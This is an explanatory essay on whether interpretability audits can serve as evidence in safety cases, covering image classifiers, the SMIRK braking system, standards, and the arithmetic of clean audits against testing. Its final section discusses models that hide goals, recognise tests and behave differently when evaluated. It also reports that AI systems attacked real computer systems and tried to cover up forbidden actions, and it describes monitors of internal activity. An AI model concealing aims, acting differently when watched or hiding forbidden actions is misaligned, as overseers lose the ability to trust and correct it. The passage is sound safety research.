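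*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, found that explanations helped people notice a shortcut. A classifier was trained on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course then saw its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, fewer than half mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and more than a third trusted the classifier. Afterwards, almost all identified the snow, and trust fell substantially. These students understood spurious correlations and had to explain how the classifier worked. Snow is also easy to recognise in a picture, whereas a faint difference between scanners would be much harder to name.

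Sixt and colleagues set a harder task. After video lessons and comprehension tests, participants judged which of five attributes mattered to a model that classified computer-drawn animals. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants did about as well with a grid of 50 images sorted by the model's output (80.8% correct) as with counterfactual images (84.5%), but they were right only 32.2% of the time with automatically discovered concepts.

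With counterfactual images, 82.3% of participants identified a subtle colour shortcut, compared with 59.2% of those using the grid. The images also led to more false alarms about the background, which the model did not rely on. Only 79.0% correctly dismissed it, compared with 95.8% using the grid, because the generated images changed the background slightly and some participants took that as a clue. Participants who expected every image to fit a rule mostly missed the colour shortcut, while some who thought in terms of tendencies found it. Training could improve people's ability to think this way.

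The blinded dermatologists who examined skin-cancer classifiers also reported features that nobody had named for them. Together these studies make the reply plausible, at least for visible shortcuts. They also suggest that some of the benefit comes from training and from comparing many images, with or without explanations. No trial described here gave bedside clinicians and trained auditors the same explanations of the same medical model. A fair comparison would include models with and without natural shortcuts, and a group of auditors who saw only images and predictions.

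Recognising a shortcut may not be enough to stop a release. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

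## How much can an interpretability audit support in a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use, and it has to convince an assessor, such as a regulator or an independent engineer. It usually consists of claims, arguments and evidence, a structure described in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). The top claim might be that an emergency braking system is safe on country roads. An argument divides this into smaller claims, for instance that the camera network finds pedestrians and that the brakes respond in time, until evidence can support each claim directly. An interpretability audit would be one piece of evidence, and its value depends on the claim it supports.

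### A published safety case for emergency braking

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. A radar detects objects on a collision course. When a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks the camera image for pedestrians, and SMIRK brakes at full power if the network detects one.

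The team followed AMLAS, a University of York method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Developers decide what the network must do for the whole system to be safe and turn this into measurable requirements. They then prepare the data, train the network, verify it on data not used in its development, and test it inside the complete system. Each stage ends with a written argument. Even for a system as limited as SMIRK, the process involves 34 items of documentation, data and results.

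SMIRK could cause harm by missing a pedestrian, although the driver might still brake in time. It could also brake for something harmless, which the driver could not prevent. The team set numerical limits for both errors and tested SMIRK against them on the verification images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector plus check for unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
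| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, so SMIRK also uses a second network that rejects objects that look unlike the training data. This brought false detections within the limit, but SMIRK then missed more pedestrians.

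Because the safety case is public, outsiders can check it. For example, the team judges its results against a limit of two or more misses in 3% of five-frame sequences, but its requirements set that limit at 1%. The combined system meets only the 3% limit.

In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for the geometric shapes in the other 13 scenarios.

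The safety case includes no interpretability audit, yet the project ran into what looks like a shortcut. The simulated roads contained only what the researchers' scripts put there, so almost every object in the training images was a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues had to add images of cylinders before the detector could tell pedestrians from simple shapes. The detector may have learned to treat anything on an empty road as a pedestrian, although the team did not test that explanation. Even after the change, it mistook some cones, spheres and pyramids for people.

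Tests with unfamiliar shapes were enough to expose this weakness. But a pyramid is a poor substitute for a deer or a road sign, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated data had too little variety. An audit of the features the detector needs to recognize a pedestrian, such as legs or a certain height, could have suggested harder test objects.

### What rules and standards require

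AMLAS requires at least one verification activity for every safety requirement, using tests or mathematical proof. For critical models, Hawkins and colleagues suggest using data from other hospitals and a verification team from outside the development group. They mention interpretability mainly in a note, where they suggest asking experts to evaluate a model's explanations. Their example is a system for diagnosing retinal disease that draws a map of the tissue. Testers could show doctors the map without the diagnosis to see whether the doctors can interpret it. This would test whether the map is readable, but not whether the network relies on a quirk of the scanner.

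Car makers work with several overlapping standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from inadequate design or perception when nothing has broken, which would include a learned shortcut. Under ISO 21448, developers test known hazardous situations, search for unknown ones and add any they find to the known list. An open-ended audit could help with that search.

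ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and calls for a safety argument supported by evidence. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but largely lets developers choose the evidence. Neither standard requires an interpretability audit.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and thresholds set in advance and to use data that represents the people and places concerned. Providers must also make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output. A manufacturer could probably meet this transparency duty with clear instructions and a well-explained score, without examining which features the network uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August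 2028 for others. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval law, which the EU is to adapt to the Act's requirements.

In the United States, FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) makes nonbinding recommendations on what manufacturers should submit. It includes a sample model card, a short standard summary of a model that could make products easier to compare. The draft treats explainability as important but not mandatory. The final version is on the B-list of FDA's guidance agenda, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

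These rules and standards allow a safety case to include an interpretability audit. Whoever writes the safety case must still show what the audit's result implies, which is hardest when the audit finds no spurious features.

### From a clean audit to a sound model

The simplest argument is that the audit found no shortcut, so the model has none. It depends on five premises:

- The explanations accurately reflect what the model uses.
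- The method can show every kind of shortcut that matters.
- The audited images bring out the shortcut.
- The auditor would notice the shortcut and recognise it as spurious.
- The model in use is the one that the auditor examined.

It is difficult to show that an explanation of a model is accurate. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) accepts that a precise, correct explanation could give a certification authority confidence, but adds that methods for proving an explanation correct were still lacking. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) discusses the objection that an explanation produced after training is separate from the model, so an unusual input can look harmless in the explanation and still cause a serious error.

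The model-randomization check can rule out some bad methods, and auditors can confirm a suspected spurious feature by changing it in an intervention test. When an audit finds no such feature, they have nothing to change, so false negatives are harder to discover than false positives.

No single method can show every kind of shortcut. Attribution maps can miss a colour cast, and concept attribution can miss anything outside its list of concepts. Using several methods helps, but nobody has a complete list of natural shortcuts to check their coverage against.

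What an audit finds also depends on which images it uses. If a marker appears in 1% of a hospital's X-rays, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37). Even if the marker appears once or twice, the auditor may not see a pattern. Generated images may not help, because generators can omit rare features too.

People can also fail to act on what an explanation shows them, as the uninformed participants in the dog-breed study did. A trained auditor would probably do better, but might still mistake a highlighted chest drain for a sign of the collapsed lung beside it.

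Finally, the model may change after the audit. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how manufacturers can describe changes to an AI device in advance and then make them without a new application. If a change involves retraining, the network may learn a new shortcut, and the old audit no longer describes the product. A safety case would need a rule for when to repeat the audit.

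If each of the five premises had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would be true only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59). These figures are invented, but an argument can be unreliable even when each of its premises is fairly reliable. Even if all five premises were true, the model could still be unsafe. The COVID-19 network that failed on an unfamiliar X-ray machine may have learned the real signs of the disease, and a pedestrian detector can miss someone because the road is dark.

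### How much a clean audit should change our minds

A clean audit can still lower the probability of a shortcut. Suppose that 30% of similar models have a serious shortcut, and that the audit finds half of these shortcuts and correctly clears 80% of sound models. Out of 100 models, 30 have a shortcut and 15 of those pass the audit. Of the 70 sound models, 56 pass. The probability that a model with a clean audit has a shortcut is therefore

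0.15 / (0.15 + 0.56) = 0.21

The audit reduces the probability of a serious shortcut from 30% to 21%, so about one in five of the models it clears still has one. The result depends heavily on how many shortcuts the audit can find, so the table varies that figure and keeps the others the same.

| Share of shortcuts that the audit finds | Probability of a shortcut after a clean audit | Probability of a shortcut after a warning |
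|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 21% | 52% |
| 80% | 10% | 63% |
| 95% | 3% | 67% |

An audit that finds only 20% of shortcuts is worthless here because it also flags 20% of sound models, so passing it doesn't change the probability that a model has a shortcut. To bring that probability below 1%, the audit would have to find more than 98% of shortcuts.

Studies with planted shortcuts can measure detection rates, but planted shortcuts are often stronger than natural ones, so these rates may overstate how well an audit detects natural shortcuts. The share of models that have a shortcut before the audit is also uncertain. A developer could make almost any audit look reassuring by assuming a high detection rate and a low share of models with shortcuts, so a safety case should show how its conclusion changes under less favourable assumptions.

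In the 50% case, a warning changes the probability of a shortcut more than a clean result does. It raises the probability from 30% to 52%, enough to justify an intervention test, which can settle whether the model uses the suspected feature. A false all-clear is more serious than a false alarm because it could lead developers to release a faulty model, while a false alarm only takes up the time needed for the test.

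A second audit helps only if it can find what the first missed. If it had the same detection and false alarm rates as the first but independent errors, a second clean result would lower the probability from 21% to 14%. If both auditors use the same method on the same images, they may share nearly all their blind spots, and the second result would then add very little.

### What failure-free testing can support

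Testing has a simpler calculation. If a model fails on a share p of independent cases, the chance that it passes n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 cases without a failure, the bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. To support a bound of one failure per million cases, a developer would need about three million cases without a failure.

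The bound covers failures from all causes together, including shortcuts and blurred images, and requires no assumption about why the model fails. A developer can tighten it by testing more cases, but there is no similarly predictable way to strengthen the evidence from a clean audit.

However, the bound applies only to the population sampled in the test. Suppose a model detects all 300 collapsed lungs in a test, and 240 of the patients have chest drains. The bound on the rate of missed cases is 1% overall but 5% for patients without drains, because the test included only 60 of them. An emergency department that sees mostly untreated patients should use the higher figure. If all 300 patients had drains, the test would provide no bound for patients without them.

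The cases must also be independent. SMIRK's verification set contained 158,066 images within 80 metres, but they count as far fewer independent cases because many were successive frames from the same simulated scene, with a small number of computer-drawn pedestrians. The 13 scenarios with geometric shapes and 13 slightly altered repeats produced no false braking. If these had been 26 random, independent encounters, the upper bound on the false-braking rate would be about 11%. That figure is only a rough guide because the team chose the scenarios to cover different combinations of speed and position.

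A safety case can also set separate limits for different conditions. Salvi and colleagues, whose monitor links driving conditions to errors by an object detector, use its readable rules to group similar conditions, such as clear weather on a city street by day. They measure the detector's error rate in each group and add a margin for sampling error:

margin = v √(γ(1 − γ) / N)

Here γ is the measured error rate, N is the number of images in the group, and v is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With errors in 5% of 400 images, the margin is 2.1 percentage points, so the safety case would use an error rate of about 7.1%. Salvi and colleagues then connect these figures to an argument about the safety of the whole vehicle.

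Interpretability is useful in their safety argument because engineers can read the rules and decide where the system should operate. The evidence for safety still comes from counting errors. The formula also fails when a group contains no errors, because γ = 0 gives a margin of zero even if the group has only ten images. The 3/n rule is safer in that case, and bounds the error rate at 3% for a group of 100 images.

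An audit may also find a shortcut that testing would miss because the shortcut works at every test site. Developers therefore have good reason to both audit and test their models, as long as they do not treat a clean audit as a measured failure rate in the safety case.

### Where an audit can help

An audit is most useful for suggesting tests, as the skin-cancer audit did when it pointed to a pink tint. In the AMLAS process, developers could respond to such a finding with a new data requirement, such as that training photographs must include a range of lighting. The safety case would then rely on the result of the colour test, so a mistaken suggestion from the audit would do little harm.

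Audits can also help developers repair a model after it fails a test. Hawkins and colleagues point out that it is hard to know how to change a trained network to correct a problem, whereas in ordinary software an engineer can look for the faulty code. Sometimes the failed images show what to change. In one of their examples, a model does worse in bright sunlight, so the developers collect more sunny images. When the failed images have nothing obvious in common, an explanation may reveal the cause, so the developers can repair the model without guessing. An explanation revealed that text was the cause in the medical foundation model PubMedCLIP.

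An audit can also help check a repair, but only alongside new tests. The melanoma classifier audited with SemanticLens was still sensitive to a red tint after researchers switched off the suspicious units, and the knee X-ray networks learned new cues when researchers blocked one. Developers should repeat the test that exposed the failure and check whether the model has started to use new features.

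They also need fresh data for that test. Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers who can see the verification data may fix the model for those examples without solving the wider problem. The same could happen with an audit if developers adjust the network until its attribution maps look acceptable. An outside team could reduce this risk by choosing new images and keeping them from the developers.

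An audit can also add a check alongside testing. Suppose external tests miss 40% of shortcuts and an audit misses 50%. If their misses are independent, only 20% of shortcuts escape both. If the audit finds only shortcuts that the tests also find, 40% still escape. Real methods probably fall between these cases, and neither tests nor audits will find a marker that is absent from every image used. Developers who count an audit as an extra layer of protection in a safety case should explain why the audit and the tests miss different shortcuts.

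*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) supports combining different kinds of evidence and proposes a framework with four categories. Some researchers expect more from explanations themselves. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) cites a case study about deciding when to take intensive-care patients off a ventilator, which found that feature importance and counterfactual examples could help verify safety at several stages of development. This is a reasonable case for using explanations during development, but it does not provide the detection rate that a clean audit would need. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) found that researchers had not yet rigorously explored the safety benefits of explanations in end-to-end driving, where one network goes from sensor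 data to a driving plan.

### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Some researchers want to use interpretability in safety cases for general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites an existing template for claims about interpretability in safety-critical systems, along with an example safety case for preventing misuse. The most ambitious claim would be that a model has no hidden goal, meaning one that its developers did not intend and that it conceals during testing.

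Proponents argue that behavioural tests may not be able to support this claim. A model might behave well because it recognises the test. Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before answering, but this may become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the reasoning happens inside the network, inspecting the network becomes more important.

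The tools for language models are also richer than most tools for X-ray classifiers. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, and says its methods make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. An auditor can question a language model, change its internal activity and compare its behaviour across thousands of prompts. An auditor of an X-ray classifier usually has only a score and a highlighted region, and must work out what the region means.

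Critics can reply that a readable explanation may have little to do with what the model does, as the tests of driving models' stated reasons showed. To check a text translation of internal activity, researchers would need to change the activity it describes and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) includes auditing and monitoring among the field's unsolved problems.

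It is also harder to measure how well an audit works for hidden aims. A hospital can confirm many diagnoses with biopsies or follow-up scans and use them to calculate a detector's error rate. Nobody has a collection of ordinary language models reliably labeled for hidden aims. Researchers can plant an aim in a model and ask auditors to find it, but as with a planted hospital tag, success may not carry over to naturally acquired aims, which could be fainter or take a different form.

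Because labels are lacking, the clean-audit calculation starts from a probability that nobody has measured. Suppose a developer believes that 1% of models like its own have a dangerous hidden aim, and again assumes that an audit finds half of them and clears 80% of sound models. A clean result lowers the probability that the developer's model has such an aim from 1% to about 0.6%, so nearly all the reassurance comes from the developer's starting belief. If the starting figure were 30%, the same result would leave a probability of about 21%, as it did for image models.

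The 3/n bound similarly depends on the test conversations being a fair sample of real ones. A million conversations without a failure would set a very low limit on the failure rate for conversations of the same kind. But that limit doesn't apply to real use if the model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently in each. Testing only patients with chest drains causes the same problem, but a hospital can correct it by finding patients without drains. A developer may not be able to make a similar correction, because they may not know how the model recognizes a test.

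Interpretability can support a safety case without proving that a model has no hidden aim. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness that it was being evaluated. Researchers used steering, which changes a model's internal activity along a chosen direction, and a simple version was more effective than complex methods. If steering makes a model less likely to treat a conversation as a test, developers can check whether it still behaves well. The safety case could then cite this behaviour as evidence, but it would also have to show that steering had not changed the model in other important ways.

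Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team says it now prefers problems directly related to safety and measures progress with experiments. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts work together. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

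Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate past misconduct. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions. Anthropic also uses interpretability tools in monitors that inspect its models' internal activity during use. Lindsey considers the tools that translate this activity into text promising, but not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

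These uses resemble the more modest roles for audits of image models. An investigation explains a known failure, and a monitor adds a check that may miss different problems than a person reading the model's answers would. Developers can measure part of a monitor's performance by planting known misbehaviour and counting how often the monitor flags it. A safety case could include that detection rate along with its limits, but a rate measured on known kinds of misbehaviour would not support a claim that the model has no hidden aim.
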